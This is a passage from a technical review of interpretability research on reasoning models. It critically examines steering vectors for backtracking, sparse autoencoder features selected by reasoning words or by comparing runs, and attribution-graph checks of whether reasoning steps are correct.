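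The negatively steered response also claims that a deck has 27 cards that are not hearts, when it has 39. GPT-4o labelled this claim as adding knowledge, so the mistake does not show up in the label counts. Venhoff and colleagues report no accuracy for any steered model. The 1,000-token limit would have made accuracy hard to measure, because both the unsteered and positively steered responses stopped before reaching an answer.

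Venhoff and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors to see whether they were distinct. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The comparison covers five behaviours in two models, including initialization and deduction but not example testing, which they did steer. Most similarities were low, but uncertainty estimation and backtracking had a moderate positive similarity in both models. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering results show these two are different mechanisms, but the results they describe are about each vector's effect on its own behaviour. Separating the two would require checking whether the backtracking vector also makes the model express more doubt.

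### Causing backtracking and relying on it

The steering test shows that a vector can make a model write more passages of a certain kind, but not that a particular backtracking sentence in an ordinary trace affected the answer. In the triangle example, the backtracking vector could add or remove sentences like "Wait, there is a right angle" without changing the model's answer of 30.

Much backtracking leaves the answer unchanged. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. They examined answer proposals, sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The models averaged between 5.7 and 10.2 proposals per trace, yet 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately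 followed at least half the proposals before the last one. These checks may still be worthwhile, since a check's result isn't available until the model has run it.

Cheng and colleagues then built two steering vectors. The commitment vector is the difference between the average activation at final proposals and the average at earlier ones. For the confidence vector, they had the model rate its confidence in each proposal from 0 to 9 and subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. They applied each vector only at the token that ends a proposal and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. The table gives the difference in this probability between steering in one direction and steering in the other.

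| Model | Commitment vector | Confidence vector |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.641 | 0.645 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.814 | 0.744 |

The two vectors control backtracking about equally well, but they are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where the confidence vector works best. The model's stated rating differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points between the two steering directions with the confidence vector, but by only 0.6 to 1.2 with the commitment vector. So a vector that steers backtracking need not be the only one that does. It also need not be the one the model uses without steering, as Cheng and colleagues note about their own result.

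They also examined activations without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, both trained with reinforcement learning, activations at final proposals tended to lie further along the confidence vector, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, although steering worked there too. Venhoff and colleagues studied only distilled models and left open whether their findings extend to RL-trained ones. The difference in correlations is some evidence that the two kinds of model differ, although in all three models activations further along the vector went with a lower probability of a backtracking word.

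### What else the averages contain

A difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of passages, including the effects of labelling mistakes. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested labels from SEAL, an earlier method that finds reflective paragraphs by keywords such as "wait". For 541 of these paragraphs, they had the model continue ten times from the point just before the paragraph. The behaviour never recurred in 292 cases, and it recurred in at least eight of the ten continuations in only 36. The average recurrence rate was 16.7%.

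To explain why this matters, they model the activation at the start of a paragraph as

$$h = z\delta + \mu + \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the direction for the behaviour, $\mu$ depends on the context and $\epsilon$ is noise. The value of $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 if it is not. If the contexts cancel out, the difference of averages is about $0.167\,\delta$ plus noise, so rescaling the vector to a fixed length enlarges the noise as well as the signal.

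Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the 36 stable paragraphs and subtracted it from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 1,024-token limit, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 49.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original SEAL vector. Five vectors built from random sets of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from the choice of paragraphs.

The original paragraph may still have been real reflection even if the rate of return is low. SEAL reads the activation at the paragraph's first token, after the random draw has produced a word like "Wait", and by then reflection may be certain to follow. The argument from low return rates applies better to the token before a passage, which Venhoff and colleagues include in their averages. Their labels come from GPT-4o rather than keywords, so the share of unstable passages could be quite different.

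Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, argue that even correctly labelled reflective passages differ from others in position, length and reasoning content, so a simple difference between the two groups' activations mixes these with reflection. They take the average of all labelled activations as a rough proxy for general reasoning and remove the part of the vector that lies along it. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (1, 0) has a component of (0.5, 0.5) along the dataset average, and subtracting that component leaves (0.5, −0.5).

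This correction had a large effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Suppressing activity along the cleaned direction shortened traces by 20.9% and left accuracy at 70.7%. Without the correction, traces became 43.4% shorter but accuracy fell to 67.2%, so a comparison based only on trace length would favour the uncorrected vector.

It also matters which tokens the activations come from. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a model would eventually do, such as whether it would refuse a request. Probes trained on activations throughout the response identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on activations from the final answer, where the behaviour had already happened, were significantly worse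 at predicting it from earlier in the trace. They conclude that ordinary difference-of-means vectors mostly detect behaviour in text the model has already written. They did not study backtracking, but the criticism plausibly applies to Venhoff and colleagues' vectors, since most of the tokens typically averaged come after the behaviour has begun.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that a difference of averages will steer reliably. The individual differences being averaged should point in similar directions, and examples with and without the behaviour should separate clearly along the resulting vector. Venhoff and colleagues report neither. Researchers can also train a vector directly instead of averaging. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains vectors to make a base model better at predicting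 a reasoning model's next token.

### Accuracy under steering

Later studies do measure accuracy, usually because their goal is to shorten traces by suppressing reflection. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports cutting inference cost by up to 43.2% without losing accuracy. Hu and colleagues ran the method with its default settings on their own models and found smaller savings. The table compares several results. Those from Cheng and colleagues are averages over their five benchmarks, with the confidence vector applied throughout the trace.

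| Study | Model | Test | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −21.8% | −0.1 |
| *ReflCtrl*, rerun by Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −13.9% | −1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −21.0% | −1.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B | Five benchmarks | −15.2% | −2.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Five benchmarks | −8.4% | −0.4 |
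| Cheng and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 32B | Five benchmarks | −20.0% | −1.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500, 4,096-token limit | −35% | +17.6 |

Much of the large gain in the last row probably comes from the token limit. Without steering, the same model scored 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 60.8% with 4,096, so it was often running out of tokens. A vector that shortens traces lets more of them reach an answer, even if the reasoning is no better. Prompting the model to reflect less raised the score to 67.2%, compared with 78.4% for the vector. *VERS* (2026) uses another method to derive a single direction for shortening traces. It found little gain over a prompt asking for concise reasoning, and a loss of 0.82 points on a school mathematics benchmark.

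The small losses elsewhere in the table suggest that models can often do without some of their reflection, at least on these benchmarks. Because the steering acts on the whole trace, we can't tell from these losses which reflective sentences were unnecessary. When Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo 3 lost 0.7 points instead of 2.3, but the reduction in length halved to 7.1%. They suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

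Steering for correctness has been less successful. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested several kinds of vector on 512 arithmetic problems, applying them before every calculation, at those and additional points, or only once. More frequent steering changed more answers, but the additional changes were mainly for the worse.

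## Sparse autoencoders trained on reasoning models, and features chosen by vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike steering vectors, needs no labelled steps, but it produces tens of thousands of features without indicating which ones relate to reasoning. Goodfire trained SAEs on the full DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and explored individual features by hand. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller distilled model and ranked its features automatically by how active they are around words such as "wait" and "maybe".

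### Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire trained two SAEs on activations from layer 37 of R1. One used a general reasoning dataset that Goodfire built and released, and the other used OpenR1-Math, a large dataset of mathematical reasoning. Because R1 is hard to run, Goodfire also published databases of the passages in which each feature is most active. According to the model card, the first upload of the "logic" SAE was the wrong file, and Goodfire replaced it on 17 April.

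Goodfire called these the first public SAEs for a "true reasoning model". The claim holds only if distilled models are excluded, because a team at Fudan University had already released SAEs for the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters in February 2025. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, lists them on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025).

Some of the features match behaviours that the labelling studies described, such as backtracking, and others are more specific. Goodfire raised a "division" feature while R1 was answering "What is 1024 times 2?" to make it use the wrong operation. Goodfire also raised an "answer quickly" feature to shorten R1's thinking about the meaning of life. These demonstrations each used a single prompt, so they show that steering can work but not how often it does.

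### Two observations about steering R1

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response. This failed with R1, and steering took effect only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found attention sinks, which are tokens with far larger activations than normal, towards the end of this opening, whereas in other models it had seen them at the start of the response.

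Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. If so, the first words of a trace may have quite different activations from the rest, which would affect any method that averages over whole traces.

The other observation concerns steering strength. Steering a feature too strongly normally makes a model fixate on it until the text becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, increasing the strength instead returned the model to its original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly detects that its activations are in a confused state and corrects for it, and that reasoning training may encourage this. Goodfire had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it, so both explanations are untested.

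McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a related effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. They steered it with SAE features unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time, and none of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

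To test whether the model was detecting the internal disturbance caused by steering, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered responses that had gone off topic and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even when there is no internal disturbance to detect.

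It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. The steered text scored 54.5 for relevance after a natural correction, 30.4 after a supplied on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 with no such passage. The wording of the correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or some internal process may help.

The Llama results weaken the idea that recovering from steering requires reasoning training or awareness of an internal state, but they don't directly test Goodfire's observation. In Llama, successful restarts peaked at moderate steering strengths and became rarer as the text broke down into repetition, whereas R1 returned to its original behaviour when the steering got stronger.

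Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, using activations from 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes turning features up and down while the model writes its chain of thought. It mainly covers the engineering, so it adds little evidence about what the features do.

### Ranking features by ten words

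Galichin and colleagues hypothesize that certain words mark moments when a model reflects, hesitates or considers an alternative. If so, features that are especially active around those words may represent the process behind them.

To find the words, they compared R1's traces for a set of mathematical problems with plain reference solutions to the same problems. They looked for the words whose frequency rose most in the traces, removed those that are very common in Google Books, and selected ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The selection involved some judgement, as the filter excluded "but" and they restored it because earlier research had linked it to reasoning. They count "but" and "another" only when capitalised, because the lowercase forms mostly appear in other contexts.

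Their measure, ReasonScore, compares a feature's activity near these words with its activity elsewhere. "Near" means the word itself, the two tokens before it and the three after it. Let $D_R$ be the tokens in these windows, $D_{\neg R}$ all the other tokens, and $\mu(i, D)$ the average strength of feature $i$ over a set of tokens $D$. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

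Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activity of all features. The factor $H_i$ penalises features that are active around only a few of the words. To compute it, Galichin and colleagues take the feature's average strength around each word $r_k$, divide by the sum over all ten words to get a share $p_i(r_k)$, and calculate the normalised entropy

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_i(r_k) \log p_i(r_k)$$

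This is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how severe the penalty is, and they chose 0.7.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of all activity near reasoning words and 0.1% of activity elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, its score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points. If it is equally active around two words and inactive around the rest, $H_i$ is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. Applying the exponent gives a factor of 0.43, so the score is 0.5 × 0.43 − 0.1, or about 0.12.

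A feature active around only one word cannot score above zero. Selecting features by ReasonScore would therefore exclude one that responded only to "wait", even if it controlled all of the model's backtracking. The penalty makes sense if the ten words reflect a shared process, but they are often used for rather different purposes, such as introducing a conclusion ("therefore") or interrupting one ("wait").

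The window can catch activity that builds up just before the model writes a reasoning word, but it also raises the scores of features that respond to whatever tends to surround these words, such as the comma after "However". A high score alone therefore can't distinguish a feature for reconsidering from one for the punctuation and phrasing that go with it.

### Whether the model needs the words

Galichin and colleagues tested how much the vocabulary matters by banning the model from writing any of the ten words while it was thinking. For comparison, they banned sets of ten randomly chosen words and averaged the results over ten sets. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, ran a similar experiment on three larger models trained with reinforcement learning. They banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but",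 "maybe" and "check", along with most tokens containing one of them. The table shows the effect on AIME 2024.

| Model | Banned words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | Ten reasoning words | 53.3% | 20.0% | −27% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | Ten random words | 53.3% | 48.6% | +7% |
| QwQ-32B | 17 reflection words | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
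| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 17 reflection words | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17 reflection words | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |

The distilled model clearly depends on being able to write its reasoning words, while the larger models performed almost as well without theirs. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also found that penalising words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but" shortened each response by about 1,000 tokens, with little loss on MATH-500.

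These experiments use different word lists as well as different models. The ten words include "let me" and "therefore", which a model may need for ordinary steps of an argument and which aren't on Wang and colleagues' list. The fall to 20.0% could therefore come partly from blocking routine phrasing. It could also come from distillation. The result for one model doesn't show that the words mark a process common to reasoning models.

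### From 65,536 features to ten

The SAE covers layer 19 of the distilled Llama model and has 65,536 features. Its training data combined ordinary conversations with R1's reasoning traces so that it could learn both general and reasoning-specific features. It explains 68.5% of the variance in the activations, so ranking its features cannot identify any part of the reasoning process that lies in the remaining 31.5%.

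Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of features by ReasonScore, which left about 200. The scores keep declining smoothly below that point, and the cutoff mainly reflects how many features people could examine. They then looked at the passages in which each feature was most active and the tokens it made more likely, and judged that 46 features represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The rest, about three-quarters, were too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

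GPT-4o grouped the features by their apparent functions and by how steering them changed the text, and the researchers reviewed the groups. The groups included self-correction, numerical checking and trying several methods. Some features fitted more than one group, and some also changed the tone or structure of a response.

Some evidence suggests that these features are not accidents of a single SAE. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on other layers and looked for features with similar activity patterns. Of the roughly 200 candidates, 39.5% had a close match in layer 15 and 60.5% in layer 23, compared with 24.0% and 31.0% of randomly chosen features. They also found features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in an SAE trained on a Nemotron model, from another family of reasoning models. But features tied to common words would probably recur too. A later section discusses a comparison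 with the base model, which gives separate evidence about where the features come from.

### Steering the selected features

Galichin and colleagues set the steering strength to a multiple of the feature's highest activation in a sample of text. They tried multiples from 1 to 8 on MATH-500 with ten features and settled on 2.

They next steered each of the 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by as much as 4 points. So most of the features that people had judged to represent reasoning did not noticeably improve accuracy. The researchers then used AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond to test the nine best features and feature 3942, which shortened responses with little loss.

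Seven of the ten features both lengthened the traces and improved performance. The table lists the most notable results, with the group GPT-4o assigned to each feature.

| Feature | Group | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 61104 | Conceptual elaboration | AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, with fewer tokens |
| 4395 | Reasoning depth | MATH-500 accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.4% |
| 16778 | Numerical checking, self-correction | Traces grew by 13.7% on AIME, 20.5% on MATH-500 and 13.9% on GPQA, with higher accuracy on all three |
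| 3942 | Edge cases and constraints | Traces shrank by 7.7% on average, with slightly lower accuracy |

One of the published examples shows how a longer trace can help. The problem is to count the different faces a Mr. Potato Head toy can have, given three hairstyles, a choice of other parts and the option of being bald. The unsteered model counted three options for hair, omitting baldness, and multiplied 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 to get 24, although the product is 48. The steered model checked whether being bald counts as an option, used four options for hair and reached the correct answer, 64. In another example, on the side length of an octagon, both models reached the right answer early, and the steered one only rechecked the answer more times.

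### How much the gains show

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The increase from 53.3% to 66.7% is therefore an increase from 16 correct answers to 20. Even if steering fixed four problems and spoiled none, the result would be weak evidence, because Galichin and colleagues tried ten features and 66.7% was the best score. Suppose ten useless features each changed the outcome of four problems at random. The chance that at least one of them would turn all four from wrong to right is

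$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.48$$

MATH-500 is much larger, and the best score there is 477 correct answers, up from 466. The strength of this evidence depends on how the results for individual problems changed. Chance would be a poor explanation if steering corrected 11 answers and spoiled none, but quite plausible if it corrected 25 and spoiled 14.

The bigger problem is that Galichin and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose the steering strength, then to pick nine of the 46 features, and then to report the gain. Some features probably did well in the first round by luck, and retesting them on the same problems does not completely remove that advantage. AIME and GPQA are fairer tests because they played no part in the selection. Steering feature 16778 improved on the baseline in both, which is perhaps the study's best evidence that steering a feature can help.

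The gains also need to be compared with how much the baseline itself changes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gives results for four features, shown below with the average number of tokens in thousands.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% (12.0) | 91.0% (3.7) | 54.0% (7.9) |
| 15136 | 60.0% (13.8) | 89.6% (4.3) | 50.5% (8.9) |
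| 17456 | 50.0% (14.2) | 93.0% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.7) |
| 46379 | 53.3% (15.5) | 92.4% (4.4) | 55.5% (9.0) |
| 62777 | 56.6% (12.9) | 93.0% (4.1) | 48.5% (8.3) |

In the later version, the unsteered model scores 53.3% on AIME, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA. Its MATH-500 score is 2.2 points higher than in the earlier version, the same as the gain from steering that Galichin and colleagues report in the abstract of the conference publication. Details of the evaluation may have changed, but the higher baseline suggests that a difference of this size can arise without steering.

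It is also unclear what the later baseline measures. The same three figures appear in the steering results as a majority vote over four answers and in the word-ban results as the accuracy of single answers. Voting usually improves accuracy, so if the baseline came from single answers and the steered scores from voting, some of the gain would come from voting rather than the features. This may just be a labelling mistake, but it makes the comparison harder to trust.

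### Longer traces as an alternative explanation

Even if the gains are real, the features may help only because they make the model write more, since any longer trace gives it more chances to notice an error. Galichin and colleagues compare steered traces with ordinary ones but not with traces lengthened in some other way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), discussed in a later section, objects that simple changes to wording can also raise scores on these benchmarks.

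Trace length can't fully explain the changes in accuracy, though. In the later version, the highest AIME score came with fewer tokens than the baseline. In the first version, all four features lengthened traces on every benchmark, but three of them lowered accuracy on GPQA. On AIME, feature 46379 produced the longest traces but improved accuracy less than feature 15136, whose traces were much shorter.

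Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, steered the same distilled Llama model on 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which it had solved without steering. They steered one feature at a time during the first 100 tokens. With three of the features, the median response grew by 21% to 39%, while accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. With the fourth, it grew by 45% and accuracy fell to 61%. So lengthening responses by steering does not reliably improve answers, and the effect on accuracy depends on which feature is steered. These features come from a different layer and a different kind of dictionary than the ones ReasonScore selected, so the experiment does not directly test the ReasonScore features.

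### Selecting features by their effect on words

Troitskii and colleagues also used vocabulary to select features, but they chose features by their effect on a word's probability instead of their activity near the word. Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns from two models' activations together, here the distilled model and its base model. They collected traces that ended just before the first "wait" and used attribution patching to estimate how much setting each of the 32,768 features to zero would change the probability of "wait". They kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

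The suppressing features were more varied. Steering them made the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or recall loosely related facts, and some were active when it was finishing. Raising the promoting features often just made it repeat "wait" until the text became incoherent. The feature that cut accuracy to 61% was a promoting one. A search for features active near "wait" could easily miss the suppressing ones, some of which may matter just as much to the model's reasoning.

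*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to several reasoning strategies. It picks keywords for each strategy and estimates how much each feature's direction would raise the model's scores for those words. This step takes little compute and reduces tens of thousands of features to several dozen, which then go through a second selection stage.

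Research outside reasoning gives some support for selecting features by their effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of Google's Gemma 2 models, gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the text that activates the feature matches the tokens it is supposed to promote. The output score measures how well the feature's effect on generated text matches those tokens. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. ReasonScore is based on where a feature is active, so it's not surprising that only nine of the 46 chosen features raised accuracy by half a point or more.

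Estimates of a feature's effect can still be wrong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a coefficient used to select features with the measured effect of small steering changes on an answer's probability. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. In four sets of results, it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs, so raising a feature that appeared to favour the answer often made the answer less likely.

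## Features found by comparing kinds of run

Researchers can also choose features by comparing runs of a model instead of using a list of words. They run the model under two conditions, one of which should involve more or better reasoning, and keep the features whose activity differs. How much this reveals about reasoning depends on what else differs between the two conditions.

### With and without worked examples

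Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, studied two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model read either the problem alone or, in the "chain-of-thought" condition, three worked examples with step-by-step solutions followed by the problem. They recorded the activation of the last input token at layer 2, before the model had written any reasoning, and trained a separate SAE for each condition.

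To test whether the features matter, they transferred some of them from one run to the other. If $h_{CoT}$ and $h_{No}$ are the feature strengths for the same problem with and without the examples, and $S$ is the set of features to transfer, the patched strengths are

$$h_{patch}[S] = h_{CoT}[S], \qquad h_{patch}[\bar S] = h_{No}[\bar S]$$

where $\bar S$ means all the other features. Suppose there are four features, with strengths (0, 3, 0, 1) after the worked examples and (2, 0, 0, 1) without them. The second feature differs most, so it goes first, and the patched strengths are (2, 3, 0, 1). The SAE's decoder turns these back into an activation. They patched it into the run without examples and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

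$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{patched}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{baseline}(\text{answer})$$

Chen and colleagues patched between 2 and 128 features, starting with those that differed most. The approximate results were:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | +2.5 with two features, later falling to +1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20,480 | +3.2 with two features, later settling at +2.4 |
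| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | No gain, falling to −8 as more features were added |
| Pythia-70M | 4,096 | Below zero throughout, with a low of −3 |

They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces features with a causal effect on the answer, but only in a large enough model.

If these are natural logarithms, an increase of 2.5 makes the answer about 12 times as likely, which could mean a rise from 5% to 60% or from 0.01% to 0.12%. Chen and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities or how many problems either model solved. Base models of this size usually solve very few GSM8K problems, so the smaller increase is more plausible. If a model can't solve a problem even with the worked examples, there may be no successful reasoning for the features to carry.

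The patch might instead carry the information that an answer comes next. The prompt with examples ends in "A:", while the description of the other prompt mentions only the problem itself. If that prompt has no "A:", the two activations come from different tokens, and at layer 2 an activation still depends heavily on its own token. A prompt with three examples that give the answers without the steps would have been a useful control. Three worked solutions and a new problem could also easily exceed the 256-token input limit, in which case the software may have cut off part of the new problem.

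Random sets of features often raised the answer's probability more than the top-ranked ones did. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But patching also replaces the whole activation with the SAE's approximation of it, and they do not say whether the baseline run went through the SAE too. If it did not, the approximation would cause some of the change whichever features they swapped. This would explain why swapping two features out of 10,240 had a larger effect than swapping 128. It would also explain how a few random features could help, even though they would mostly be inactive in both runs and swapping inactive features does nothing.

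It is also unclear which SAE they used for the patching. The formula needs a single dictionary, because features with the same number in separately trained SAEs are unrelated. If each activation went through the SAE for its own condition, the patch mixed unrelated features.

Chen and colleagues also report that the features were easier to interpret with worked examples. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each feature, and the score was the correlation between the activity predicted from that description and the feature's actual activity. In the larger model, the average score was 0.056 with the examples and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but the descriptions predicted almost none of the activity in either case.

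### Thinking and an empty thinking section

Models distilled from R1 write their trace between two markers and then give a solution. If the software fills in both markers with nothing between them, the model goes straight to the solution. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two modes in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. This model is a better subject than Pythia because it writes long traces and can solve many of the problems.

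The researchers trained one SAE on 108 million tokens from the thinking mode and another on 65 million tokens from the mode with an empty thinking section. Both SAEs take activations from layer 13 and have 65,536 features. For each mode, the researchers kept the 20 features with the highest total activity over all tokens.

Features were not matched across the two modes' SAEs. Feature 4416, the most active in the thinking mode, often responds to trial and error, as in "Let's see" or "isn't working". Feature 10770, the most active in the other mode, responds mainly to mathematical formatting. The two features could reflect separate functions, but each SAE might also contain a close equivalent of the other's feature, ranked lower. Either SAE can process any activation from layer 13, so running both on the same text would have shown whether such equivalents exist.

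The top 20 features had an average activation of about 9.0 and a maximum of about 75 in thinking mode, compared with 11.7 and 60 in direct-answering mode. Cheng, Lu and colleagues describe thinking as sparse and intense, and direct answering as more diffuse. But both SAEs allow exactly 20 active features per token, so the modes cannot differ in the number of features active at each token. The SAEs were also trained on different amounts of text and with different batch sizes, which could affect activation strengths.

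The next table gives their results by difficulty, with the thinking mode first in each pair. The third column shows how many of the 100 most strongly activated tokens came from the mode's leading feature. The last two columns show what kinds of token activated any of the top 20 features.

| Difficulty | Problems | From the leading feature | Reasoning words | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
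| Easy | 40 | 82% / 37% | 6.1% / 2.9% | 15.6% / 22.3% |
| Medium | 60 | 96% / 83% | 5.5% / 5.3% | 14.6% / 14.5% |
| Hard | 503 | 100% / 100% | 6.9% / 4.4% | 13.1% / 14.0% |

Cheng, Lu and colleagues conclude that the thinking mode uses a stable pathway, while the other mode uses different features depending on difficulty. But the harder sets also contain more problems, and so more tokens to choose from. Even if difficulty has no effect, a larger share of the top 100 will then come from whichever feature reaches the highest values. Taking the same number of tokens from each set would remove this bias.

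They also describe thinking as verbal and direct answering as symbolic. The table supports this mainly for easy problems, since the two modes are almost the same in both respects on medium ones. Even the difference on easy problems may only reflect the text, because a finished solution naturally contains more formulas than a trace. Checking this would require comparing the percentages with how common each kind of token is in the two sets of text.

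Cheng, Lu and colleagues also intervened while the model was writing its trace, suppressing one at a time the three features that were most active in the thinking mode on easy problems.

| Suppressed feature | Change in length | Change in variety of words | Change in words like "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | Boxed answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | −63% | +34.2 | 0% |
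| 4416 | +410% | −37% | −19.4 | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −42% | −4.3 | 0% |

Mathematical formatting also fell sharply each time. They interpret this as evidence that the same features support both reasoning and formal structure, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more. A simpler explanation is that suppression made the model repeat itself, so it never got as far as boxing an answer. Repetition would also lengthen the trace and reduce the variety of words.

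Suppressing features this active removes a large part of the activation, which could break the model whatever the features represent. Cheng, Lu and colleagues do not report suppressing other features of similar strength for comparison, and they do not report the accuracy of the answers. So the experiment shows that the model needs these features to write normally, but not whether they are specific to reasoning.

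### Correct and incorrect steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for differences in how a model computes correct and incorrect steps, a comparison that keeps the task and the prompt the same. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, because they thought search and backtracking would obscure the computation behind a single step.

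They first replaced the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the model can run with the transcoder in the MLP's place. They then built an attribution graph for each step. An attribution graph maps one computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the possible next tokens, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to later ones.

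Zhao and colleagues kept the part of each graph that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output. They summarised it with statistics including the number of active features, their average strength, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and how densely the nodes are connected. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested the classifier on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the two kinds of expression, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which both methods agreed. They don't report accuracy, which would be misleading. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were incorrect, so a classifier that called every step correct would be 99.8% accurate. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier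 gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one, with 50% expected from guessing.

For each measure, the table compares the classifier with the best of ten baselines, which use either the model's output probabilities or its activations. The last two columns show how many correct steps a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | AUROC, graph | AUROC, best baseline | False alarms, graph | False alarms, best baseline |
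|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
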